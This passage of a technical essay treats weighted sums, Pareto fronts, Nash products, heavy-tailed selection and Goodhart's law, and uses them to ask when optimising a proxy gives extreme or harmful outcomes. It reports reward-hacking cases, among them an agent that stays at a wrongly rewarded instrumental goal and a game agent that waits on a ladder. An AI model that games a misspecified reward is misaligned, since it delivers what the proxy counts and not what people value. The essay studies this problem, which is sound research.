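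Luo and Pappas also work through a case where a vertex is a compromise. A sensor tracks a moving system, modelled on a pendulum-like robot, and sends updates over a channel that delivers only 30 per cent of its messages. The aims are to keep the receiver's estimate accurate and to transmit rarely. Each vertex of the front is a simple rule under which the sensor transmits once enough time has passed since the last successful update. If each transmission carries a fixed penalty, one rule from the middle of the front is best for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1. Optimising the weighted sum still selects a vertex, as the theorem requires, but this vertex serves both aims reasonably well.

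The tendency to pick a vertex also depends on the score being a weighted sum. Luo and Pappas tried a penalty that rises steeply as the sensor's transmission time approaches 60 per cent, because heavy use can wear out the equipment. The best policy was then on an edge between two vertices, and the sensor could follow it by randomising between two neighbouring rules.

### Units and normalisation

Weights mean nothing until we know the units of the scores. Multiplying a score by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c:

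w₁ × (c·y₁) = (c·w₁) × y₁

If a reservoir's operators switch from megawatt-hours to kilowatt-hours, every power score becomes 1,000 times larger. Unless they also change the weights, power then counts 1,000 times as much relative to irrigation, so equal weights can give the two objectives very different influence on the result.

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) describes a method meant to exclude the ends of a front, where a tiny gain on one objective can require a large loss on another. On a smooth convex front, the ratio of the weights equals the slope at the chosen point. The method tilts the line of equal scores by a fixed angle so that neither weight is too small compared with the other, which keeps the optimiser away from the steepest and flattest parts. On the quarter disc, a tilt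 of 10 degrees moves the choice from (1, 0) to about (0.98, 0.17), so the second objective gains 17 per cent of its maximum and the first loses less than 2 per cent.

The method worked well on a sphere with three objectives, but on an ellipsoid with half-widths of 1, 3 and 9 it also excluded relevant parts of the front. We can see why by maximising with equal weights on the same ellipsoid. The three objectives reach about 10, 31 and 94 per cent of their best values because the third has the largest numbers. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp fixed this by *normalising* the objectives, shifting and rescaling each one so that its values on the front run from 0 to 1. Equal weights then give each objective about 58 per cent of its best value.

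Normalisation corrects for different units, but it can't curve a straight front. If a straight front runs from (10, 0) to (0, 100), equal weights choose (0, 100). After normalisation the two ends tie, and a slight preference for either objective selects the end where that objective is highest. Limiting the weights doesn't help much either when the front is nearly straight. The 10-degree tilt lets one weight be about 5.7 times the other, and at p = 1.1 weights in that ratio leave y at less than a ten-millionth of x.

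The ranges used for normalisation also depend on what is feasible. If a new turbine doubles a dam's maximum power output, each unit of power counts for half as much in the weighted sum, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose the operators divide 10 units of water between power and irrigation, so that x + y = 10, and weight the two scores by 0.6 and 0.4. If each score is the number of units, power gets all the water, because every unit moved to irrigation lowers the weighted sum by 0.2.

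Now suppose each score is the *square root* of the number of units, so that each unit adds less than the one before. The operators maximise

0.6√x + 0.4√y

A little more water adds 0.3/√x per unit if it goes to power and 0.2/√y if it goes to the farms. These rates are equal when y/x = 4/9, which gives a split of about 6.9 units for power and 3.1 for the farms.

The possible ways to divide the water are the same as before, but the front has a different shape because the scores have changed. If u = √x and v = √y, the line x + y = 10 becomes

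u² + v² = 10

which is the arc of a circle. More generally, if each score is the amount of water raised to a power a between 0 and 1, the front has the earlier form with p = 1/a. The curvature of a front therefore depends partly on how we score the outcomes. More water still means a higher score, so the same divisions are Pareto-optimal and the same ones are corners. What changes is how much the weighted sum gains or loses between them.

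The split depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. With a = 0.9, returns are nearly constant and the split is about (9.8, 0.2). With logarithms instead of square roots, each objective gets water in proportion to its weight, so the split is (6, 4). Maximising a sum of logarithms with equal weights is the same as maximising the product of the amounts, which is why maximising the Nash product divided the water equally in the earlier reservoir example.

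Some kinds of diminishing returns still allow a corner. If the scores are log(1 + x) and log(1 + y), the return per unit on the first drop of water for the farms is finite, so all 10 units go to power if its weight is at least 11 times that of irrigation. With square roots, the return per unit grows without limit as an objective's share approaches zero, so every objective with a positive weight gets some water.

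### Armstrong's robot

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong used a small example to ask when it is reasonable to pursue one objective and neglect another. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In the example, a robot is on a row of three squares, and each turn it can move one square or stay where it is. One possible reward function gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives the same reward for every turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to the first being correct and 49.9 per cent to the second, and it cannot learn more.

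Its expected reward is a weighted sum, with the probabilities as weights. The best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in its beliefs is enough to make this the best policy, as we would expect on a straight front.

Armstrong argues that this is less foolish than it looks. Someone who cares only about the right-hand reward, but doesn't yet know which function the robot will find more probable, would approve of a robot that commits to the likelier one. It gives them an even chance of the full reward, whereas a robot that walked back and forth would waste turns on the centre square. They would object only after learning that the robot found the other function more probable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the argument depends on the robot being unable to learn which reward is correct. If it could gather evidence,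 doing so would almost always be better than settling on either the likelier function or the average.

Armstrong then makes the returns diminish very slowly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log(n) + 1) instead of 1. He also makes the robot discount future rewards, because otherwise no policy is best. The robot now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever its discount rate, as long as it gives both reward functions some probability.

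These slowly diminishing returns rule out permanent neglect, but they still allow near-permanent neglect when the weights are lopsided. With natural logarithms, a robot that is 90 per cent sure of the left-hand reward spends about 3,000 turns on the left before the next turn there is worth less than a first turn on the right. At 99 per cent, this takes more than 10⁴² turns.

In another version the returns are constant again, but extra squares serve both functions. One gives 0.7 under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and another gives the reverse. The robot with 50.1 per cent confidence in the left-hand function expects about 0.60 a turn on the first of these, against 0.501 on the left square, so it goes there and stays. Armstrong calls this a gain from trade between the reward functions, because the robot gives up 0.3 on one and gets 0.5 on the other. A robot that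 simply maximised the likelier function would stay on the left square. A robot maximising the weighted sum also returns to the left square once it is more than 62.5 per cent sure of the left-hand function, because this front has flat sides and the compromise is one of its vertices.

Conflict between the functions has the opposite effect. In Armstrong's last example, one square gives 1.5 under the left-hand function and −0.1 under the right-hand one, and another square gives the reverse. The robot chooses the first square, which scores lower on the right-hand function than doing nothing would. Armstrong originally described such cases as negative-sum. An anonymous commenter pointed out that the total reward, 1.4, was higher than the 1.2 available from the earlier compromise. The problem was that the best square for one function was bad for the other. Armstrong agreed and corrected the post.

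The commenter said that on a rounded front, the robot needs lopsided beliefs before it will choose an extreme policy, assuming the rewards are on comparable scales. On a straight or inward-bending front, they said, moderate beliefs are enough, and normalisation affects only the point at which the robot switches from one extreme to the other. They expected real fronts to have stretches of both kinds, with the rounded stretches usually preventing the robot from pursuing one objective exclusively. The formula for y/x supports the claim about rounded fronts, but a front can be rounded everywhere and still be so close to straight that beliefs of 60 and 40 per cent lead to a near-corner.

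Armstrong thinks people fear single-minded optimisation partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would seem worse to them than one with both. He proposes including the diminishing returns explicitly in what the AI learns. A commenter worried that the exact shape of those returns would be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would bring back a slightly milder version of the same problem. In the water example, if the square root is correct but the operators use a power of 0.9, the farms get 0.2 units instead of 3.1.

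Averaging over several guesses may not solve this, because the functions whose returns diminish slowly produce the largest numbers and dominate the average. Armstrong proposed renormalising the functions. Suppose the operators think it equally likely that the right score is the amount of water or its square root. If they average the two without rescaling, the split is about (9.5, 0.5). If they rescale both functions so that 10 units of water score 1, it is about (8.5, 1.5). Rescaling gives the farms three times as much water, but still half of what they would get if the operators knew that the square root was right.

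## Does stronger search push the choice toward a corner?

A stronger optimiser reaches and compares more options, and finds the best one more reliably. Whether it also makes more lopsided trade-offs depends on how the extra options change the shape of the front.

### More resources, same weights

If every feasible score becomes 1,000 times larger, so does every weighted sum, and the options keep their ranking. On the earlier four-sided region, the best option under equal weights moves from (7, 7) to (7,000, 7,000), and under weights of 3 and 1 it moves from (10, 0) to (10,000, 0). Growing the front evenly therefore doesn't push the choice toward or away from a corner.

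Extra resources can have this effect even when returns diminish. The reservoir operators who maximised 0.6√x + 0.4√y gave the farms 4 units of water for every 9 that went to power. This ratio doesn't depend on the total, so the farms would get about 31 per cent whether there were ten units of water or ten million.

The proportions do change if returns diminish at different rates. Let an optimiser divide R units of a resource between two objectives and maximise

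r₁^0.9 + r₂^0.5, with r₁ + r₂ = R

At the best split, one more unit would add the same amount to either score, so

0.9·r₁^(−0.1) = 0.5·r₂^(−0.5), which gives r₂ ≈ 0.31·r₁^0.2

| R | Amount for objective 2 | Its share of the resource | Its score, as a share of the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 29% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.0005% | 0.2% |

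With a million units, one more unit still adds about 0.23 to the first objective's score. The return on the second objective falls to that rate after 4.9 units, so the remaining units all go to the first.

The last row is a near-corner, because the second score is 2.2 out of a possible 1,000. But that score is four times what it was when R was 1, and the second objective gets 17 times as much of the resource, so its level has risen even though its share has become extreme.

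Whether the share or the amount matters depends on what the objective measures. If it measures the grain supply of a village that needs 3 units, the village starves when R is 1 and has plenty when R is a million. If it measures the village's voting power, only the share matters. Having 0.0005 per cent of the votes is worthless, so the square root of the amount is the wrong score to use.

The falling share also depends on keeping the weights fixed. If the optimiser normalised both scores at every R, the second objective would get 29 per cent of the resource however large R became. Normalising this way amounts to raising the second objective's relative weight as R grows, to about 250 times the original when R is a million.

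### When one objective becomes easier to achieve

In that example the second objective never gets less of the resource as R grows. It can lose out if new technology makes the other objective easier to achieve. Consider the straight front

x/a + y/b = 1, with b = 10

where a is the highest feasible value of x and b the highest feasible value of y. With equal weights the optimiser compares (a, 0), which scores a, with (0, 10), which scores 10. It chooses (0, 10) when a is 9.9 and (10.1, 0) when a is 10.1. A 2 per cent improvement in the technology for x takes y from its highest feasible value to its lowest, although (0, 10) is still available.

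The optimiser was already at a corner before the improvement, so it has jumped from one corner to another. On a rounded front, growth of this kind can move the best point from a compromise to near a corner. Take the quarter ellipse x²/a² + y²/100 = 1 and equal weights again. The best point is about (7.1, 7.1) when a is 10, (99.5, 1.0) when a is 100 and (1,000, 0.1) when a is 1,000. Here both the level of y and its share fall towards zero.

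The Nash product, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, behaves differently. On the straight front it is

xy = 10x(1 − x/a)

which is largest at x = a/2. The choice is therefore (a/2, 5), and y keeps half of its best value however large a becomes. By the theorem on convex fronts, some weights must fit this point, and their ratio is 1/a to 1/10. They are equal when a is 10, and when a is 1,000 the weight on x is a hundredth of the weight on y. The product avoids the jump because its implied weights move with the front.

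This works on any convex front where no score can fall below zero, provided that some option gives every objective a positive score. Let p be the choice under the Nash product of m objectives. A small step from p towards a feasible vector y would raise the product if y₁/p₁ + … + yₘ/pₘ were greater than m. Since p is already the best choice, every feasible y satisfies

y₁/p₁ + y₂/p₂ + … + yₘ/pₘ ≤ m

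Let y be the option that does best on objective i, with a score of Mᵢ. None of the terms on the left is negative, so Mᵢ/pᵢ can't exceed m, and pᵢ is at least Mᵢ/m. With two objectives, each gets at least half of its highest feasible score. With a hundred objectives on one budget, each gets at least 1 per cent of its highest feasible score, whereas the best vertex under a weighted sum gives ninety-nine of them nothing.

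### Geometric and arithmetic averages

In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of LessWrong posts, Scott Garrabrant (2022) argues for using products much more widely. The title is his name for a group of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average. Unlike an arithmetic average, which is a weighted sum, a geometric average multiplies the numbers after raising each to the power of its weight. Besides Nash bargaining, the group includes Kelly betting, in which a gambler maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth.

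One post, *Respecting your Local Preferences*, describes a person who is two-thirds in favour of saving the world and one-third in favour of playing video games. The world-saving part points out that 2/3 is bigger than 1/3 and demands all the person's time. This is what a weighted sum recommends on a straight front. Under Nash bargaining the person maximises

t^(2/3) × (1 − t)^(1/3)

where t is the share of time spent on saving the world. The best value of t is 2/3, so each part gets time in proportion to its weight.

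Garrabrant argues partly from evolution. Given enough time, people who bet by Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up with all the money, so natural selection might favour people who think this way. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* he concedes that some of his arguments are rather weak.

The product also has problems that a weighted sum doesn't have, such as needing a zero point for each score. On the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), the product of the scores is highest at (5, 5). If we count the second score from −30 instead of 0, the product becomes x(y + 30), and the best choice is (10, 0). Each objective is still guaranteed half of its largest possible gain, but the second objective's gain is already counted as 30 when its score is 0.

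The result of maximising the product also depends on how the objectives are divided. Garrabrant extends his example to five possible worlds, where an hour of world-saving does one to five times as much good. If the person's two parts bargain once over all five, they agree to play games all the time in the two worlds where effort achieves least and never in the other three, which is a corner in every world. Garrabrant objects that the wish to play games is local, since games played in one world do nothing for a person in another. He therefore splits that wish into five, with a fifth of its weight for each world. The share of time spent on saving the world is then 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 in the five worlds. Splitting the wish this way would not change the result of a weighted sum.

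A third difficulty is that maximising the product can reverse a preference when chance is involved. Suppose the operators of a reservoir must choose between A = (1, 6) and B = (3, 3). The products are 6 and 9, so they choose B. Now suppose they must plan in advance, with an even chance that a flood will force them to accept C = (10, 0) instead. Planning on A gives averages of (5.5, 3) and a product of 16.5, while planning on B gives (6.5, 1.5) and a product of 9.75. So they plan on A, but if the flood doesn't come and they compare the options afresh, they will want B. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility, as Harsanyi assumed, never reverses its preference like this. Garrabrant accepts the point, and he states in the title of one piece that geometric rationality does not satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.

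A product of averages can also be higher for a lottery than for any option in it, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains. On the menu at the start, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has average scores of 5 and 5. Their product is 25, which beats the 16 of the compromise (4, 4), so maximising the product selects a gamble between two corners. Thompson sampling, another of Garrabrant's examples, also randomises. According to *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, it chooses each action as often as that action would be best under a randomly drawn hypothesis. Armstrong's robot, with 50.1 per cent confidence in the left-hand reward, would pick the left square 50.1 per cent of the time instead of always. If it picks only once, it still neglects one of the rewards completely.

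Finally, the product behaves like a weighted sum when the optimiser controls only a small part of the total, because a logarithm is almost straight over a short distance. If each objective already has a million units from elsewhere and the optimiser can add either 1.01 units to one or 1 unit to the other, it will put everything into the first objective.

### The best of a million random options

Search can also get stronger by trying more options from the same source. Suppose an optimiser draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of scores on two objectives. The two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

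With equal weights, the total score is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, so the best total is about 6.9. On average, each objective contributes half of that, about 3.4. A search for the first objective alone would typically find an option that scores about 4.9 on that objective and has an ordinary score on the other.

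The result is a compromise because high scores become rare so quickly. The relative frequency of an option with scores u and v is

e^(−(u² + v²)/2)

For a fixed total, u² + v² is smallest when the two scores are equal. Options with 3.4 on each objective are more than 100,000 times as common as options with 6.9 on one and 0 on the other.

The same formula shows what more search does. Among n options, an optimiser can expect to find scores roughly as far out as

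u² + v² = 2 ln n

which is a circle whose radius grows with n. Stronger search therefore enlarges the front evenly, and the weights pick a direction on it, as they did on the quarter disc. Weights of 3 and 4 lead to about (2.9, 3.9) when n is a million. With equal weights, the average score on each objective is 2.3 for a thousand options and 4.3 for a billion. The typical gap between the two scores stays the same size as n grows, so in proportion they become more equal.

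As before, the result depends on the units. If the first score varies ten times as much as the second, the option with the highest equally weighted sum is about 4.8 standard deviations above average on the first score and only 0.5 above average on the second.

Conflict between the objectives makes the result less reliable. If their correlation is −0.9, the best of a million candidates averages only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each objective. The split between the two varies by chance by nearly as much, so about a quarter of the time one objective ends up below average.

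### Heavy tails

The answer changes if very high scores are more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose the objectives' scores are still independent, but each exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. This is a *power law*, a type of heavy-tailed distribution.

The best total in a million options is now typically about 1,700, and nearly all of it comes from one objective. The other scores about 1.4, which is the median for a random draw, so the search has not improved it. This is again because one very high score is much more likely than two scores half as high. The chance that a particular objective exceeds 1,700 is about 1 in 3 million, while the chance that both exceed 850 is about 1 in 500 billion.

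*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on LessWrong, explains where one pattern gives way to the other. If the frequency of a score x falls roughly like e^(−x^p), the best total is a compromise when p is above 1 and comes almost entirely from one objective when p is below 1. At p = 1 every split of a given total is equally likely. The scores that an optimiser can expect to find among n options lie roughly within

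x^p + y^p ≤ ln n

so this is the earlier family of fronts again. More search makes the front bigger, and the tails of the distributions determine how it curves.

The post is mainly about a proxy U = V + X, where V is what the designers value and X is an independent error. When V and X have the same heavy tails, selecting for a very high U produces either a large V or a large X, with equal probability. If X has sufficiently heavier tails than V, then in the limit the high U comes entirely from the error, and the average V is no higher than it would be without selection. This result requires X to be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and its tail to outgrow V's by more than a linear factor. If the tails of X are lighter than exponential, as with a normal distribution, V keeps rising as selection gets stronger, unless V has a maximum. The same mathematics applies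 if X is a second objective that somebody chose deliberately, so all the benefit of a strong enough search goes to the objective with the heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, studied whether the measure and the goal in the same sum still rise together among the highest-scoring options. With normally distributed goals and errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. With a power-law error and a goal between 0 and 1, it can become negative, so the very highest measures go with lower values of the goal. Their rule of thumb for this kind of error is that if the measure has an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping fewer than the top 49 per cent of options can be counter-productive. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

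They describe such selection as harmful only in comparison with milder selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that, as long as the error is independent of the goal, choosing a high total never makes the goal worse on average than choosing at random.

According to the post, independence is a strong assumption, and more ambitious plans will probably have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. For listed objectives, dependence could help avoid a corner. If the scale of a plan multiplies both scores and only the scale is heavy-tailed, the plan with the best total will usually score high on both. The post also gives the caveat that training an AI isn't the same as drawing options at random and keeping the best, because training methods have their own biases.

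Even with independent power laws, the million options typically include a good compromise that scores at least 35 on both objectives. Maximising the lower of the two scores would find it. A weighted sum instead selects an option that scores 1,700 and 1.4. The Nash product falls between the two, typically selecting an option that scores about 600 and 8. It can't guarantee half of the best score here because the reachable options form a front that bends sharply inward. The search is equally strong under all three rules, so the differences in this example come from the rules themselves.

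### Long lists of objectives

An optimiser that only has to avoid dominated options needs no weights, but with many objectives this requirement rules out very little. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain this by dividing the space around any option into regions according to whether each score is better or worse, which gives 2^k regions for k objectives. Every score is better in one region and worse in another. In the remaining 2^k − 2 regions, the options neither dominate the original option nor are dominated by it. With ten objectives, only one region in 1,024 contains options that are better on all of them.

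If n options have independent random scores on k objectives, the expected number of Pareto-optimal ones is approximately

(ln n)^(k − 1) / (k − 1)!

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives this formula for a fixed k and a very large n. With ten objectives, it is inaccurate even for a million options, giving about 51,000 where an exact calculation gives about 103,000. The table shows the more exact figures.

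| Objectives | Expected number of Pareto-optimal options in a million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 104 |
| 5 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 103,000 |
| 40 | all but about one |

Ilienko and Jin proved that practically every option becomes Pareto-optimal once k rises far enough above 2 ln n / ln 2, or about 2.885 ln n. A short calculation shows where this number comes from. The chance that one random option beats another on all k objectives is 1/2^k, and there are about n² ordered pairs of options, so the expected number of pairs in which one dominates the other is about

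n² / 2^k

This falls to 1 when k = 2 ln n / ln 2. For a million options, that is 40 objectives.

So with 40 objectives, an optimiser that picks any Pareto-optimal option does hardly better than one that picks at random. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a random option has an 87 per cent chance of scoring below 0.05 on at least one objective, which makes it a near-corner if it is Pareto-optimal. About ten of the million options would score above 0.25 on everything, but the dominance test does not favour them over other Pareto-optimal options.

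If the number of objectives stays fixed, more search helps because the undominated share of the options shrinks as the number of options grows, but it takes an enormous number of options. When objectives are independent, each extra one doubles the number of pairs a search must examine to find one option that dominates another. Real objectives are rarely independent, and when they are positively correlated, dominance rules out more options.

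### Options that resist dominance

Evolutionary algorithms, for example, search by keeping a population of options, making new ones by varying and combining the old, and discarding the worst. Many discard dominated options first. The studies below minimise their objectives, so lower scores are better.

Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001), in *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs*, found that this method can fail on a very simple problem. An option consists of two numbers, x and y, each between −50 and 50, and its three penalties are

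x², (x − 20)² and y²

The Pareto-optimal options have y = 0 and x between 0 and 20. The option (8, 40) is far from these, with penalties of 64, 144 and 1,600. The option (12, 6) looks much better overall, with penalties of 144, 64 and 36, but it doesn't dominate (8, 40) because its first penalty is higher. Only options with x exactly equal to 8 and y closer to zero can dominate it, and random variation almost never produces one. Ikeda and colleagues called options like (8, 40) *dominance-resistant solutions*. They are terrible on at least one objective, but the search hardly ever finds anything that dominates them. In this problem they fill about 20 per cent of the search space, and the algorithm's population spread out over all of it.

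To fix this, they relaxed the definition of dominance so that a large gain on one objective could make up for a small loss on another. When a unit of one penalty had to count for at least a ninth of a unit of any other, the population gathered near the true front. The relaxed rule also removed the ends of the front, leaving x between 2 and 18. This is similar to Geoffrion's condition, which limits how much moving away from a point can gain on one objective relative to the loss on another.

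*Effects of Dominance Resistant Solutions* (Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such solutions harm NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm that selects by dominance. On one standard test problem, each Pareto-optimal option has penalties that add up to 0.5, and the worst possible total is about 551. The average total in NSGA-II's final population was 0.505 with three objectives, 171 with eight and 432 with ten. The average stayed at about 0.5 throughout for an algorithm that used weights to steer each option in its own direction.

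NSGA-II's tie-break was also partly responsible. When no option in the population dominates another, the algorithm keeps the options farthest from their neighbours to maintain variety. An option with an enormous penalty is far from all the others, so the tie-break drove the population towards such options. Ishibuchi and colleagues then moved each penalty 1 per cent of the way towards the average of all that option's penalties. With ten objectives, this raised NSGA-II's result on a standard measure of quality from 0 to 17.4, close to the best rival's 17.8. On a harder problem, NSGA-II reached about half of the best rival's result with the same change, and nearly all of it with a 5 per cent change.

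Their experiments also show that weighted sums find little variety on a straight front. On a new problem with such a front, a weighted-sum algorithm therefore scored much lower than the others on the quality measure when there were three objectives. With ten objectives, however, it reached the front exactly, while most of the others finished far from it.

*Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) defines an option's resistance as 1 divided by the chance that a random draw dominates it. Resistance is infinite for options that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, like A = (10, 0) when A′ = (10, 1) is also available. Near such options it is finite but very large, and it rises more steeply when more of the objectives cannot improve without a loss elsewhere. None of the algorithms tested in the paper handled every version of the problem.

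Dominance-resistant solutions, however, persist because the search is weak. For each one, some feasible solution dominates it, and an optimiser that could reliably find the dominating solution would discard the dominated one. Such an optimiser would still keep the solutions at the true ends of the front, because no feasible solution dominates them.

Selection by Pareto dominance does not always fail when there are many objectives. In *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ishibuchi's group compared NSGA-II with four weight-based algorithms on 18 types of problem. With ten objectives, NSGA-II beat all four on nine types and failed badly on three. Those three resembled the popular test problems, in which the feasible region widens away from the Pareto front, so solutions can score very badly.

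## Can the result be terrible even if every objective that matters is included?

The result can still be terrible, because a list of objectives doesn't settle how much of one is worth giving up for another. So far, "extreme" has described where a corner lies on the front. Whether a result is terrible depends on how much people value it, and they may value one corner highly and another hardly at all. Researchers call the objective that an optimiser maximises a *proxy*, because it stands in for what people value. A proxy can leave out something that matters, or it can include everything but trade it off at the wrong rates.

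### When an objective is missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's remark about variables that an objective leaves out. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Every attribute uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible level. If the proxy depends on only some attributes and the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes.

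Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is therefore 20, with 5 on each score. If no score can fall below zero, a system that maximises only the sum of the first two scores raises them to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. That is worse than the original total of 18 if the site began with scores of 3, 3, 6 and 6, but better than the original total of 8 if it began with 2 on each.

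Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that driving the missing attributes to their minimum might do no harm, but their second theorem gives conditions under which it must. If moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable (their *compactness* condition), then optimising any incomplete proxy will push true value below any given level, as long as some missing attribute can fall far enough.

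Neth (2026) makes two criticisms of this result in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, the theorem predicts a loss only when the lowest level of a missing attribute is bad enough, and that level may be mild, as it was for the site that began with 2 on each score. Second, the compactness condition requires that going far enough in any direction makes the world worse than any given level. This excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can still do damage when such a limit exists.

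Neth suggests two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that is best for people keeps some missing attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives people the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The website satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best state has 5 on every score. It satisfies Actual Balance if its total starts at 18 but not if it starts at 8, because the total can't exceed 17.3 without any diversity.

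Neth calculates that the proxy leaves the website 5.9 worse off than the best possible state would. Compared with the status quo, it leaves the website 3.9 worse off in the first case and 6.1 better off in the second. It would be worth the designers giving up as much as 5.9 if that let them find out what they really value and maximise it instead.

The website's final state is Pareto-optimal on all four scores, so a dominance test that included the two missing scores would still not have ruled it out.

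### The right objectives at the wrong rates

Neth also mentions proxies that include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Suppose people value 2a + b and the optimiser maximises a + 2b. The table shows the results for three fronts from the earlier family.

| Front | Optimiser's choice (a, b) | Its value to people | Best possible value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² = 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 | 2.24 | 80% |
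| a^1.1 + b^1.1 = 1 | (0.001, 0.9996) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| a + b = 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 50% |

On the quarter disc, the best point lies in the direction of the weights, so the share that people get is the cosine of the angle between their weights and the optimiser's. Here the angle is about 37 degrees and the cosine is 0.8. If the angle were 10 degrees, they would lose only 1.5 per cent.

On the straight front, a tiny error in the weights can switch the choice from one corner to the other, but this also does little harm because the two corners are worth almost the same. If people value 1.01a + b and the optimiser maximises a + 1.01b, it chooses (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and they lose about 1 per cent.

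There is a general limit on the loss when all scores and weights are positive or zero. Let W be people's weighted sum and V the optimiser's, and suppose that the optimiser's weight on each objective is between r and R times people's weight. If the optimiser chooses p and people would have chosen q, then

W(p) ≥ V(p)/R ≥ V(q)/R ≥ (r/R) × W(q)

The middle step holds because p is the optimiser's best point. In the example r is 1/2 and R is 2, so people get at least a quarter of the best possible value, whatever the shape of the front. The result can be close to that minimum. On a straight front from (10, 0) to (0, 5.1), the optimiser scores the ends at 10 and 10.2 and chooses the second. That end is worth 5.1 to people and the first is worth 20, so they get just over a quarter of the best possible value.

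This protection disappears when an outcome can do harm as well as good. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give an example with three states. An agent earns nothing in a "common" state, loses 1 for each turn at an "instrumental goal", and earns a large reward at a "terminal goal", which it can reach only through the instrumental goal. After each visit to the terminal goal, it spends a long time back in the common state. The objectives are the shares of time spent in the three states, and the rewards are their weights.

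Suppose the large reward is 20 and each round trip takes 100 turns, with one turn at each goal. The agent earns 19 per trip, or 0.19 a turn, which is the best it can do. Now suppose the designers give the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a useful step. Under this proxy, the round trip scores 0.21 a turn, while staying at the instrumental goal scores 1. So the agent stays there, and its true reward is −1 a turn, the worst average possible.

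The error of 2 is small compared with the reward of 20, but the agent can reach 20 so rarely that its true average can only range from −1 to 0.19, and the error is larger than that whole range. Whether a proxy is nearly right therefore depends on what the agent can achieve as well as on the size of the rewards. Van Roy also describes an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human choices between clips of play. To get an important key, the player has to climb a ladder. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there, probably because people had preferred clips that made progress towards the key.

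### A proxy for every point on the front

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, worked out how bad the result can be when the proxy includes every attribute but may trade them off in any way. Each state of the world has a vector s of attributes, a value to people U(s) and a proxy score V(s). Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute always raises both. They call such a V a *tradeoff proxy*, and it doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

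They define an optimiser by what it does to the probabilities of different states. It starts from a distribution in which any state is possible, and it has some amount of power k. With no power, it leaves the distribution alone. As k grows, the expected score under the proxy never falls, and it approaches the highest score available. The probability also concentrates on states whose scores are as close as you like to the highest. One example, the *Boltzmann optimiser*, multiplies the starting probability of each state by

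e^(k × score)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two states start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely when k is 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when k is 10.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected value to people ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. This definition is demanding because a single exception rules a proxy out. On the straight front a + b = 1, the proxy a + b scores every point equally, so some optimisers will end at (0, 1) and others at (1, 0). If people value 2a + b, the first point is worth 1 to them and the second is worth 2, so the proxy isn't 1-catastrophic.

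The theorem applies to any bounded feasible set and any η below the highest feasible value of U:

some tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic if and only if some Pareto-optimal point s* has U(s*) ≤ η

Here the Pareto-optimal points include any that feasible states approach without quite reaching.

One half of the proof uses the fact that the best point for a tradeoff proxy must be Pareto-optimal, as it must be with positive weights. Some optimiser ends at that point, so the proxy can be η-catastrophic only if people value the point at η or less.

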